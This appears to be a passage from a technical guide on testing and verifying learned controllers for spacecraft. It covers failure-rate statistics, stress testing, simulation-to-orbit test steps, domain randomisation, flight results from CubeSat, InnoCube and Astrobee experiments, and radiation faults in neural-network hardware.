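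Space teams have met similar limits. The STARS programme worked with Stanford researchers on proofs for a docking network. Hobbs and colleagues call the result state of the art, but say it also shows that current methods suit only networks with few inputs and outputs that control vehicles with fairly simple dynamics. For now, a team can realistically aim to prove properties of a small controller during one phase of flight, but has to rely on testing for the camera network and the mission as a whole.

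### What a series of clean tests proves

Suppose a network fails in a fraction p of approaches. If the approaches are independent, the chance that n of them in a row all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A high failure rate would make a long series of successes unlikely. Engineers usually rule out any value of p that would give such a series less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95 per cent upper bound is

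p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is roughly 3/n, which is where the earlier rule for planning tests came from.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that fails almost one time in three could therefore still pass all eight demonstrations. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. If engineers then retrain the network to fix the failure, they must start the test count again from zero, because the earlier tests were of a different network.

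The formula assumes that each test is an independent, random draw from the conditions the mission will meet. Three thousand images from one approach don't count as 3,000 tests, because they share the same lighting, camera and target. The bound also applies to only one approach. A servicer that makes 100 approaches, each with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, has almost a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once.

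Simulated tests limit the failure rate only in the simulator. Suppose the simulator omits lens contamination, and the lens is dirty in 2 per cent of real approaches. In the worst case, the network fails in all of them. Even if the simulator is perfect in every other way, the bound on the real failure rate after 3,000 clean runs is

0.98 × 0.1% + 2% ≈ 2.1%

More simulated runs cannot reduce this below 2 per cent. Only real images of dirty lenses, a better simulator or a rule against flying with a dirty lens can do that. Closed-loop tests on flight hardware can reveal other omissions, but they are too slow to replace thousands of simulated runs.

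### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random tests rarely find rare failures. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to look for them. Researchers developed it to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. The algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise and thruster errors, and tries to make the system fail in the most probable way:

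maximise log p(d(1)) + log p(d(2)) + … + log p(d(T)), provided that the run ends in failure

Here d(t) is the disturbance at step t, and p is its probability density under the engineers' model. Until the algorithm causes a failure, it earns a better score the closer it comes to one.

Suppose the servicer can hit the solar panel in two ways. One requires a single thruster error five standard deviations from normal. The other requires ten measurement errors in a row, each of one standard deviation. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each one lowers the log-likelihood of the failure by half the square of its size in standard deviations. The single large error lowers it by 25/2 = 12.5, and the ten small ones together lower it by 10 × 1/2 = 5. The second failure is therefore about e^7.5, or 1,800, times as likely by this measure, but an engineer who tests only extreme faults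 would miss it.

The ranking's accuracy depends on the disturbance model. If real measurement errors tend to persist from one image to the next, the second failure is even more likely than calculated. The search can also miss failures, so finding none doesn't prove that the system is safe. Its runs don't give a failure rate either, because the algorithm selected disturbances to find failures.

### NASA's runway centreline tracker

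In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) tested a learned component together with the aircraft it steered. A camera on the wing of an uncrewed aircraft films the runway. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller steers it back to the centre.

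The researchers, based at NASA's Ames Research Center, ran the system in the X-Plane flight simulator. Each trip down the runway took about three minutes, so 3,000 clean runs would have taken 150 hours on one simulator. Their analysis program, SYSAI, needs fewer runs because it picks the most informative ones. After each run, it updates a statistical model of where the system succeeds and fails, then chooses the next run, usually near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. For example, the researchers mapped which starting positions and headings could take the aircraft more than 40 feet from the centreline.

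The tracker worked adequately in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 pm. The network's training images were all taken at 9 am. In the afternoon, the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that was absent from the training images, and the tracker in effect stopped working. The training runs also followed typical paths from the start of the runway, so they did not cover an aircraft that joins it halfway along. A table of the training positions and headings would have revealed this gap, but it would have revealed the shadow problem only if someone had thought to include the time of day.

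He and Schumann also compared two networks. One was slightly biased when the aircraft was left of the centreline, and the other made large errors far to the right. The aircraft tracked the centreline satisfactorily with either network because the controller tolerated these errors. When the researchers simulated dirt on the lens, the network that performed better overall failed if the dirt covered certain parts of the image, while the other was less sensitive to dirt. A team that chose between them by average accuracy would have missed this difference.

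The researchers turned these findings into operating rules, such as switching networks when dirt covers a critical area. One rule allows the tracker to run from 9 am to 2.30 pm, which seems too generous because they also report that performance dropped after 2 pm. The study provides strong evidence about where this tracker fails, but it does not establish how often it would fail on a real runway. All the images were simulated, and because SYSAI concentrates its runs near the safety boundary, engineers can't use the number of successful runs in the failure-free formula.

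### Bounding errors with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which set the recovery deadline for the guard in the previous section, can also bound a network's errors. The team takes the largest error from each of 99 approaches that it did not use for training, and sorts these errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 1.8 centimetres, a new approach has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within that limit. The team doesn't need to understand the network or assume that its errors follow a bell curve.

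It does have to assume that the new approach is exchangeable with the earlier 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 was equally likely. This assumption fails if rendered images look different from real ones or if the camera degrades in orbit. The AI's own actions can also break it. If engineers improve the controller after collecting the 99 approaches, the servicer will follow different paths and the network will receive different images.

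The 95 per cent is also an average over all conditions. If nine approaches in ten are sunlit, the limit could hold in 99 per cent of those and only 59 per cent of the shadowed ones:

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%

The team can calculate a separate limit for each condition, but each limit requires at least 19 approaches, so covering all 120 combinations in the docking domain would take 2,280 approaches. Zheng and colleagues suggest that limits that vary with the system's state could become part of the contract between a network and the rules that use its output.

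Bounding rare errors requires far more data. The team would need data from at least 9,999 approaches to find a limit that at most one approach in 10,000 exceeds. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to setting a guard's thresholds than to proving that catastrophic errors almost never happen.

### What Remote Agent's failure revealed

In May 1999, an AI system called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe far from Earth. Remote Agent had three components, none of them learned: a planner, a program that diagnosed faults, and an executive that carried out the plans by running many tasks at once.

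Two years earlier, Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and John Penix at NASA's Ames Research Center had analysed part of the executive. They wrote a simplified model of it and checked the model with SPIN, a program that explores every order in which the steps of parallel tasks can happen. They found five errors, most of them concurrency errors, in which tasks interfere with each other only if their steps happen in certain orders. The developers believed ordinary testing would probably have missed them.

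On the second day of the flight experiment, the executive stopped and failed to turn off the probe's engine on schedule. One task had checked for an event and found that it hadn't happened. Before that task started waiting for the event, another task signalled that it had happened. The first task missed the signal and kept waiting, while the second waited for the first. The programmers had left out a lock that would have prevented the signal from arriving between the check and the wait. The 1997 analysis had found the same kind of error in a different part of the software. The team later resumed the experiment and met its objectives.

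The formal analysis had worked on the code it covered, but nobody had used its findings to check the rest. When a team finds an error through a proof, it should search the whole system for the same pattern, including the parts it doesn't plan to verify.

Testing had also missed the error, because the tasks had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. By the failure-free formula, 3,000 races without a failure still allow a failure rate of one in 1,000 per race. At that rate, software that runs many races a day could soon deadlock. The formula also holds only if the timing in flight matches the timing on the ground.

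A modern system with a verified neural network has the same weakness. In *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a review from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Lin and Logsdon warn that evidence about a model does not automatically extend to the full autonomous system. On the servicer, a proof about the docking controller does not cover the software that sends it measurements. If that software freezes and keeps sending the last position, the controller can behave exactly as proved and still steer the probe into the solar panel.

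## Testing in steps from simulation to orbit

Proofs and simulated tests cover only what their models include. To find out what the models omit, engineers replace parts of the simulation with real ones, starting with the flight processor and ending with the space environment. If the controller fails after one change, they can start by checking what changed. The early steps cost little enough to repeat thousands of times, so engineers can save the expensive ones for what can only be tested on real hardware.

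### Why a replay does not test a controller

Replaying recorded data can hide the effects of even a small delay. Suppose a satellite points 8 degrees away from its target, and its controller corrects the full error at each step. In a recorded run, the errors are 8, 0, 0 and 0 degrees. New flight software then delivers every command one step late. When engineers replay the recording, they see a correction of 8 degrees followed by zeros. The commands are all the right size, so the delay looks harmless.

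In flight, each correction responds to an old error:

e(t+1) = e(t) − e(t−1)

Here e(t) is the error at step t. The errors are now 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 and 8 degrees, and the satellite swings back and forth forever because another correction is still to come each time it reaches its target. A replay can't reveal this, because the recorded errors fall to zero whatever the controller does. Shadow mode, in which the AI runs on live data without controlling anything, can't reveal it either.

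A replay is still useful for measuring how long software takes to run. It can also test a network that only interprets images, provided the recorded images resemble those the mission will produce.

### What each step can reveal

A simple simulation uses textbook equations and runs fast enough for thousands of trials. Engineers can use it to search for failures and spot a badly chosen reward or requirement. It can't reveal problems caused by anything the equations leave out, such as a reaction wheel reaching its top speed.

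A detailed simulation adds such limits and models more of the spacecraft, including solar panels that bend and fuel that sloshes. Engineers should check it against measurements from real components. If they train and test in the same simulator, a controller that exploits one of the simulator's errors will score well both times. The US Naval Research Laboratory avoided this by using two simulators for a network that flies Astrobee, the robot inside the space station. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained the network in one simulator and tested it in another, which NASA had built around Astrobee's own control software.

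In a processor-in-the-loop test, the flight processor runs the controller while another computer simulates the spacecraft. The two exchange messages in the format used in flight. The test can expose missed deadlines, mismatched units and lost messages, but the simulated sensors and actuators may still behave better than real ones.

A hardware-in-the-loop test adds real components, such as the attitude control board and the reaction wheels. It can reveal a wheel that responds slowly or a board that rejects a command. But the wheels spin on a bench, and the satellite turns only in the simulation. In Hobbs and colleagues' setup, the simulator calculated this motion from the control board's data. The team had not yet injected faults or measured the force the actuators produced, so its tests could not show how the network would handle a broken sensor or reveal a wheel that produced less torque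 than the data implied.

In robotic emulation, a machine on the ground moves as the spacecraft would. This is most useful for testing cameras and tasks that involve contact, such as docking. Robot arms and drones usually work at a reduced scale, so one metre in the laboratory might represent a kilometre in space. A positioning error of one centimetre then represents an error of ten metres. Errors of this size test a controller severely, but a failure may be due to the laboratory equipment rather than the controller. Other testbeds restrict motion. On its granite table, Astrobee can slide in two directions and turn about one axis, which covers only three of the six ways it can move in orbit.

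Only a flight test combines all the real conditions, but operators can afford only a few and usually have just one vehicle. The first flights should therefore test a function whose failure the spacecraft can survive.

Hobbs and colleagues call for defined criteria for moving from one step to the next but don't publish numerical ones, so a project has to set its own. The following would be reasonable.

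| Step | What to require before moving on |
|---|---|
| Simple simulation | The controller meets its numerical limits in random runs, and engineers can explain every failure they found by searching |
| Detailed simulation | The limits still hold with masses, delays and sensor errors that training did not include |
| Processor in the loop | The longest computation fits the deadline with time to spare, and the commands match those in simulation |
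| Hardware in the loop | The measured delays and errors lie within the simulated ranges, and injected faults trigger the guard |
| Robotic emulation, if the task involves cameras or contact | The controller completes the task with real images or real contact, and the guard stops it when it fails |
| First flight | Operators have a tested way to stop the AI, a time limit, and a safe state to return to |

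If engineers change the controller at any step, they should repeat the earlier steps, because a fix for a timing problem can easily make the pointing worse. The simple simulations take little time to rerun.

### The simulation-to-reality gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that engineers often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap is the difference between a controller's results in each:

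performance gap = |J(simulation) − J(reality)|

Here J is the controller's expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. No team can remove the reality gap, because every simulator leaves something out, and some omissions are easy to miss. For example, few simulators model the drop in a battery's voltage under load, which reduces the torque a motor can deliver. But a controller that tolerates such differences can still have a small performance gap.

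Training can also widen the gap because it reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulator. For instance, if the simulated wheels respond instantly, the network may learn to reverse them faster than real wheels can respond.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation. In each training run, the simulator sets the vehicle's mass, sensor noise, delays and other properties at random within set ranges, so the network has to learn behaviour that works across them. *GzDRL* (2026) reports a simulated test with a drone that balances a pendulum. The researchers trained one network on a fixed model of the drone and another on models whose mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10 per cent. Across 1,000 runs with varied properties, the second network's average reward was 643, compared with 440 for the first. The test varied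 the same properties as the training, so it doesn't show how either network would perform if something changed that the researchers had not thought to vary.

Wider ranges can also make a controller too cautious. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the important properties as accurately as practical and randomising only what remains uncertain. It also recommends testing with settings and delays held back from training.

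The order of training matters too. For Astrobee, Stewart and colleagues trained a network on a curriculum that started with short, simple moves and gradually added longer ones, larger turns and changes in mass. In simulation, this network reached its goal in 92 per cent of runs, compared with about 10 per cent for one trained without a curriculum. These figures are for a constant mass, so most of the benefit came from learning the basic task better. In a separate undocking test, Astrobee's conventional controller tolerated changes in mass about as well as the learned controllers.

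Domain randomisation doesn't guarantee that safety limits hold on the real machine. Suppose a project trains a controller on ten simulated versions of a satellite and allows it to break a speed limit in 1 per cent of runs, averaged across all ten. The controller could meet this target by never breaking the limit on nine versions and breaking it in 10 per cent of runs on the tenth. If the real satellite resembles the tenth version, the risk is ten times what the project accepted.

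As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, propose a remedy. At each step of training, their method gives several randomised simulators the same state and command and measures how much their predictions of the next state differ. It then adds this disagreement, v, to the safety cost c:

adjusted cost = c + λv

The constant λ sets how cautious the training is. The controller learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree, because the real machine is harder to predict there. A proof by As and colleagues shows that the real system then meets its safety limit if the mismatch with reality is bounded and the penalty is large enough to cover it. They also report that the method kept two real robots within their limits. However, if all the simulators omit the same effect, they can agree on a wrong prediction, and the method won't detect the danger.

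### The Aerospace Corporation's pointing network

Hobbs and colleagues, many of whom work at the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, tested a learned controller, a neural network, in most of these steps. It flew on a 6U CubeSat, a small satellite built from six standard 10-centimetre units. The network had to keep a sensor pointed within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It chose where the satellite should point, and the satellite's conventional attitude control system turned it.

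The team trained the network on textbook equations and ran thousands of simple simulations, including some that searched for failures. It then used a more detailed model of the satellite, followed by ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. It skipped robotic emulation, mainly because the network used no camera-based or other perception.

The processor tests exposed two problems. The network was sending new directions before the satellite had settled from the previous turn, so the team reduced how often it sent them. The calculation of the pointing commands also contained an error. The team found both problems on the ground, but would have launched with them if it had relied only on the thousands of simple simulations.

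In orbit, the network tracked the target until the Sun came close to it, then turned the sensor away and kept the required distance from the Sun. To compare this with the ground tests, the team generated results for each step from the satellite's starting state in the flight. The attitudes usually agreed to within 5 degrees. The differences were largest while the satellite was settling after big turns.

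This is good evidence that the ground tests represented this satellite's motion well. It is weaker evidence that they could have predicted that motion, because the team supplied the starting state after the flight. Engineers don't know that state exactly before a flight, so they can predict only a range of likely behaviour. Eight hardware tests were also far too few to measure reliability, according to the failure-free formula.

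### What the BetterNet watchdog predicted

The team's watchdog, BetterNet, uses the intermediate values that a network's nodes compute before its output. The team fitted a statistical model to simulations, relating these values to whether the satellite met its two pointing requirements. During a flight, BetterNet estimates from these values the probability that the controller will meet both requirements. It also calculates an outlier score, which rises when the situation differs from those simulations.

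When the team evaluated BetterNet on flight data, its predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. At about 1,250 seconds, the sensor moved more than 30 degrees from its target. Almost six minutes of warning would give a spacecraft time to switch controllers or postpone an observation.

However, the network missed its target because it was correctly avoiding the Sun. Once the Sun is within 15 degrees of the target, no direction satisfies both the pointing and Sun-avoidance requirements. The Sun's motion is predictable, so a conventional calculation could also have warned of the conflict. A watchdog is more valuable for failures that nobody can calculate in advance, which this flight did not test. The outlier score stayed low throughout, so there is also no evidence from orbit that BetterNet recognises unfamiliar conditions.

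Hobbs and colleagues report one such scenario and give no rate of false alarms or missed failures. A project that wants to use a watchdog should set its alarm threshold before the test, then count the alarms in both successful and failed runs. Otherwise, anyone looking at the graph afterwards can pick out the drop that came before the failure.

### InnoCube's learned attitude controller

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin launched in January 2025. In *LeLaR*, the Würzburg team gave its network more direct control than the Aerospace Corporation did. Once a second, the network received data about the satellite's attitude, rotation, wheel speeds and surrounding magnetic field, and commanded a torque for each of the three reaction wheels. Each computation took about 38 milliseconds on a 40-megahertz processor.

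Before randomising the simulation, the team recorded sensor noise in a vacuum chamber and used telemetry to refine its estimates of the satellite's moments of inertia, which determine how hard it is to turn. During training, the team varied each moment of inertia by up to 15 per cent and made the sensor noise 20 per cent larger than measured. InnoCube was also unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's magnetic field tended to rotate it. Magnetic coils partly cancelled this effect, and the team varied how well they did so in the simulator.

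The team tightened the safety limits after loading the network onto the satellite but before its first test. It still flew the existing network, with software that cut off any excessive wheel command. On 30 October 2025, the network turned the satellite to its target, and the satellite settled within 1 degree on every axis after 114 seconds.

Training had placed no limit on how fast the satellite could turn, so larger turns might have triggered a shutdown. The team therefore retrained the network with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, half the new limit. The team also penalized abrupt changes in the commands, to stop the network from satisfying the speed rule by switching the wheels rapidly back and forth.

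The wheels behaved in ways the simulator had not modeled. A wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, and the delay differed from wheel to wheel. Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes did not respond to commands for several seconds and then suddenly caught up. The network still reached its target, but in one such case it took 132 seconds.

In December 2025, the team commanded the same turn six times in a row. The network settled in 36 to 38 seconds in simulation but took 44 to 96 seconds in orbit. In both cases it then held the satellite within 1 degree. Several of these turns would be too slow for a mission that needs to photograph a target within a minute.

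The team left the wheel delays out of the simulator because it wanted to show that the network could adapt to them without having trained on them. This made the experiment better, but an operational mission should add such delays to its simulator. Repeatedly starting the wheels in a hardware-in-the-loop test might have revealed the delays before launch, and the team could have included them in training.

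### The comparison with a conventional controller

The team gave InnoCube's standard controller, a short formula of the conventional kind, the same two sequences of turns.

| Sequence | Learned controller, settled within 1° | Standard controller, settled within 1° | Limit at which the standard controller settled every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, mostly identical | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1.8° |
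| Six different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2.0° |

These results don't show that learning produces better controllers. The satellite's original mission never needed pointing more accurate than 17 degrees, so the engineers who tuned the standard controller by hand had no reason to aim for 1 degree. The Würzburg team acknowledges this and presents the comparison as a reference. A fair comparison would give an experienced engineer the same target, simulator and flight data. The standard controller also moved the satellite more smoothly.

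The accuracy figures measure only how closely the satellite's estimated attitude matched its target. InnoCube has no star camera, and in these tests it estimated its attitude only by adding up gyroscope readings from an assumed starting point. Any drift in the gyroscopes would make the satellite point somewhere else without changing the recorded error, so a camera aimed at a real target could be off by more than that error.

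The evidence consists of a few short turns on a satellite that can tumble without being damaged. This is far too little to show that AI can be reliably used in safety-critical missions, although the University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025), which announced the first test, presents the test as showing this.

### How the projects limited the harm

The Würzburg team carried out a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) to decide what the AI must not be allowed to do. The most serious failures it found involved the satellite spinning too fast, which could strain InnoCube's flexible antennas and disrupt communication and power. The team then built a two-part safety cage. One part restricted the wheels' speed and acceleration. The other compared telemetry with fixed limits and switched the AI off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any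 axis. No unsupervised experiment could last more than 15 minutes.

At first, the wheels could reach 1,000 revolutions per minute on two axes and 500 on the third, the satellite's long axis. The team later raised these caps to 1,500 and 700. If the satellite and its wheels start at rest, a wheel can turn the satellite no faster than

(wheel inertia × wheel speed) / satellite inertia

With the team's figures for the long axis, this gives about 17 degrees per second at 500 revolutions per minute and 24 at 700. The original cap could therefore keep the satellite below the limit without monitoring. With the higher cap, the satellite depended on the monitor to switch off the AI in time. Engineers who relax one limit in a guard should check whether another limit depends on it.

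| | Aerospace Corporation's CubeSat | InnoCube |
|---|---|---|
| What the network commands | A pointing direction | A torque for each wheel |
| What stands between it and the wheels | Conventional attitude control | Caps on wheel speed and torque |
| Main danger the team guarded against | Pointing the sensor at the Sun | Spinning too fast |
| Protection during flight | A guard, with a watchdog to predict poor performance | A monitor that switches the AI off |
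| Evidence about that protection | Guard results unpublished, watchdog evaluated in one reported scenario | The monitor never had to switch the AI off |

Letting the network choose only directions removes some dangers, because the conventional controller decides how hard to drive the wheels. But an accurate turn towards the Sun can still damage a sensor. InnoCube's network could cause harm more directly, so its protection had to cover the wheels. There were no shutdowns, which is a good sign for the network but means the flights did not test whether the monitor works. The team could test this by temporarily lowering a limit so that a harmless turn triggers the monitor.

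Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* that their network controlled the Astrobee robot in flight for about seven minutes on 27 May 2025. During the first attempt to dock, the robot's position error exceeded a preset threshold, so the software automatically switched to the conventional controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, and the network docked successfully. Chapin and colleagues could not establish why the first attempt failed but suspect that the robot had misjudged its position. If so, the conventional controller was relying on the same faulty estimate, and holding still was safer than trying to finish the docking.

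Each fallback worked, or would have worked, because the vehicle had a safe way to wait. InnoCube can safely switch off its controller because it has solar panels on all its long sides and can charge its battery while tumbling. If the refuelling servicer switched off its controller, it would drift towards the other satellite.

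## Keeping the AI correct on radiation-exposed computers

A network that passed every test on the ground can still change in orbit. Radiation can alter the memory that stores its frozen weights and the chip that multiplies them. The team has to detect these changes, undo them, and keep the spacecraft safe in the meantime.

### What particles do to electronics

A fast proton or heavier ion leaves a trail of electric charge as it crosses a chip. If enough charge collects in a memory cell, a stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse. This error, called a single-event upset, does no lasting damage, and rewriting the cell corrects it. A strike on control logic can cause a functional interrupt, in which the whole chip hangs until something restarts it. In a latch-up, the particle opens a path for a large current that can burn out the chip unless the power is cut quickly.

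Accumulated radiation dose damages chips more slowly. Charge builds up in their insulating layers over months or years and degrades the transistors. Engineers measure dose in rads, and a krad is 1,000 rads.

*Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes an AI chip for satellites, cites about 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ upsets per bit per day for one commercial memory in geostationary orbit. At that rate, Astrobee's trajectory network, with about 288,000 weights of 32 bits each, would have about one flipped bit every 23 days. A language model with 27 billion one-byte weights would have about 1,000 a day. Rates vary widely with the orbit and the type of memory, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

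### Why a network can hide the damage

Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number:

weight = (−1)^s × m × 2^(e − 127)

A 32-bit floating-point weight has one bit for the sign s, eight for the exponent e, and 23, called the mantissa, for m, which is at least 1 and less than 2. A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, m = 1 and e = 126. The effect of an upset depends on which bit it flips.

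| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit, worth 64 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit, worth 128 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

In the last row, e rises from 126 to 254, so the power of two in the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. That one weight then dominates its layer. Most flips hit the mantissa and change the weight by at most half. Later layers can absorb such changes, and a classifier outputs only the class with the highest score, so its answer often stays the same.

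Engineers use fault injection to find out which bits affect a network's output when flipped. They flip a bit in software, run the test data, record how the output changes, restore the bit and repeat. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) applied this method to a network that detects anomalies in satellite data. Flips in the lower mantissa bits did no harm, while most fatal faults came from the highest exponent bit.

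Many networks store their weights as 8-bit integers, which prevents a bit flip from producing the enormous values possible with floating-point weights. If the largest weight is 1, the worst flip turns 0.5 into about −0.5. But each remaining bit matters more, and the highest bit isn't always the most harmful, so engineers still have to measure the effects of flips.

*SANAI* (2026) found that the damage from flipped bits in an image classifier was concentrated in about 1 per cent of its weights. The layers containing those weights made up a quarter of the model, and protecting them kept the classifier accurate when 6 per cent of their bits were flipped. However, the test assumed that the rest of the memory, which stored the protective code, had no flipped bits, and radiation would hit that memory too.

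Flipping stored weights also misses faults in the chip's logic. Beam tests, in which engineers run the chip in front of a particle accelerator, include those faults, but *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) notes that engineers can observe few signals inside the chip. They can use beam tests to measure how often the chip fails and fault injection to help explain why.

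### Memory protection, reloading and limits

The main defences differ in what they cost.

| Defence | Extra memory | Extra time | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | 12.5% with 8 check bits per 64 bits | Little | Little |
| Checking and reloading weights | A protected copy and a checksum | One pass through the weights per check | Some, during checks |
| Limits on internal values | A few numbers per layer | A comparison or two per value | Little |
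| Three copies on separate processors | Two more copies | Only the vote | At least twice the original power |
| Three runs on one processor | None, or two more copies of the weights | Twice the original time | Twice the original energy |

Error-correcting memory usually corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. On some chips, it corrects the data it returns but leaves the stored bit wrong, so a second flip in the same word can make the word uncorrectable. Software therefore has to rewrite the memory at intervals, a process called scrubbing.

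Scrubbing can't help when one particle flips several bits in a word. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) simulated particle strikes, a third of which did this. Error correction let them wait 1.62 times as long before reloading the weights if they accepted a 5 per cent rise in the network's error, but only 1.07 times as long for a 50 per cent rise. Their own method trains the network so that software can estimate damaged values from the undamaged ones. It made the two intervals 2.04 and 1.96 times as long without storing extra copies, though only in simulation.

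Software checks the weights by calculating a checksum, a short number derived from all of them, and comparing it with the value recorded before launch. If the two differ, the software reloads the weights. With one check a minute, the refuelling servicer's docking network could send up to 600 wrong measurements before the software detected the error.

A checksum also covers only the memory it reads, and the chip may hold a damaged copy of the same data elsewhere. Running the AI on a stored image with a known answer tests the whole path from input to output. Doing this after every ten real images adds 10 per cent to the computing time and can expose a lasting fault within ten real images, provided the fault also changes the output for the stored image.

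Limiting a network's internal values stops a corrupted weight from dominating the output. The team records the range of values each layer produces in ground tests, and the flight software cuts off anything outside that range. The code must also handle "not a number" (NaN), which a flipped exponent bit can produce. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a test for values above the limit doesn't catch it.

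Ma and Bloom warn that these limits suit classifiers better than networks that output a measurement, because a measurement depends on the exact size of the internal values. The docking network outputs a measurement, so it could still misplace the port by several centimetres after the cut-off.

### Triple voting

In triple voting, three copies of a computation run and a voter takes the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability p and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

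3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 1 per cent, this is 0.0297 + 0.0001 = 0.0298 per cent, or about 0.03 per cent.

This improvement applies only to errors that occur independently in each copy. Suppose the network misreads 1 per cent of images because its training data left out certain shadows. All three copies receive the same image, do the same arithmetic and produce the same wrong answer, so the error rate stays at 1 per cent.

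Hardware faults can also affect several copies at once. Austin, Major and colleagues (2025), in *Single-event upset simulation and detection in configuration memory*, used fault injection to reproduce a fault that had affected several processor cores simultaneously in orbit. If one error in ten affects all three copies, the error rate after voting is about 0.12 per cent, four times the rate for independent errors. The voter also needs protection, because a fault in it can override three correct answers.

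*Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) proposes triplicating only the most important weights to save memory. Keeping two extra copies of 1 per cent of the weights increases the memory they need by 2 per cent, but the copies don't protect against errors in the arithmetic.

Little test evidence supports voting in AI chips. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) surveyed designs for reconfigurable chips and found only one research group that had combined triplication with scrubbing and reported a failure rate from beam tests.

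### Hardened processors and commercial accelerators

Manufacturers design radiation-hardened processors to resist upsets, latch-up and dose. Military Embedded Systems' *COTS edge AI accelerators* (2026), an article favourable to commercial chips, says typical hardened processors perform a few billion to a few tens of billions of calculations a second, use 5 to 15 watts and often cost more than $50,000 each. The maker of the SAKURA-II, a commercial accelerator, reports that it performs 60 trillion calculations a second using 8 watts. These are simpler 8-bit calculations, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is still very large.

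Small control networks may not need that speed, since those in the STARS timing tests ran in a fraction of a millisecond on a radiation-tolerant board. An accelerator is easier to justify for processing camera images.

Three recent beam tests show how commercial chips fail.

| Chip | Particles | Exposure | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Trillium TPU | Protons, 67 MeV | Up to 15 krad on one chip | A silent error about every 17 rad, an uncorrectable memory error every 44 rad, and memory irregularities from 2 krad |
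| EdgeCortix SAKURA-II | Heavy ions | More than 10 million ions per cm² | Hangs, brief score changes, and wrong detections that lasted until a restart |
| AMD Zynq UltraScale+ | Protons, 20 to 58 MeV | About 18 krad, measured in water | Seven interruptions and two cases of silent wrong output |

Radiation dose was not the main problem in Google's test. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), which reports the test, estimates a dose of 750 rad over five years in low orbit behind heavy shielding. The memory showed no irregularities until the dose reached almost three times that estimate, and it caused no permanent failures.

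Silent errors are more worrying. At a dose of 150 rad a year, the Google chip would produce about nine of them annually. The paper converts this to roughly one failure in 3 million inferences, at one inference a second, and describes that rate as probably acceptable. But the tests stopped at the first significant error, so they couldn't measure how many wrong answers one fault would cause.

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) had a network repeatedly classify ten images. In one sequence, it gave 61 correct answers and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the images showed a bird. The program kept running and returned answers every 23 to 24 milliseconds as usual, and a memory test just beforehand had found nothing. The wrong answers continued until a scheduled reload ended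 the sequence.

There may have been more silent errors than the two found, because the researchers had records of the answers for only 62 of 92 blocks of images. All nine failures occurred under a wider beam that also hit the board's external memory, which had no error correction. But the researchers used the wider beam later, after the board had absorbed more radiation, so they could not confidently attribute the failures to the memory.

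In *EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*, Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2025) saw no latch-up in the SAKURA-II chip. For an 800-kilometre orbit, they predict just under one functional interrupt in seven years and recommend checking that the chip works at least once a week. For geostationary orbit, they predict 0.75 interrupts in five years and recommend checking at least once a day.

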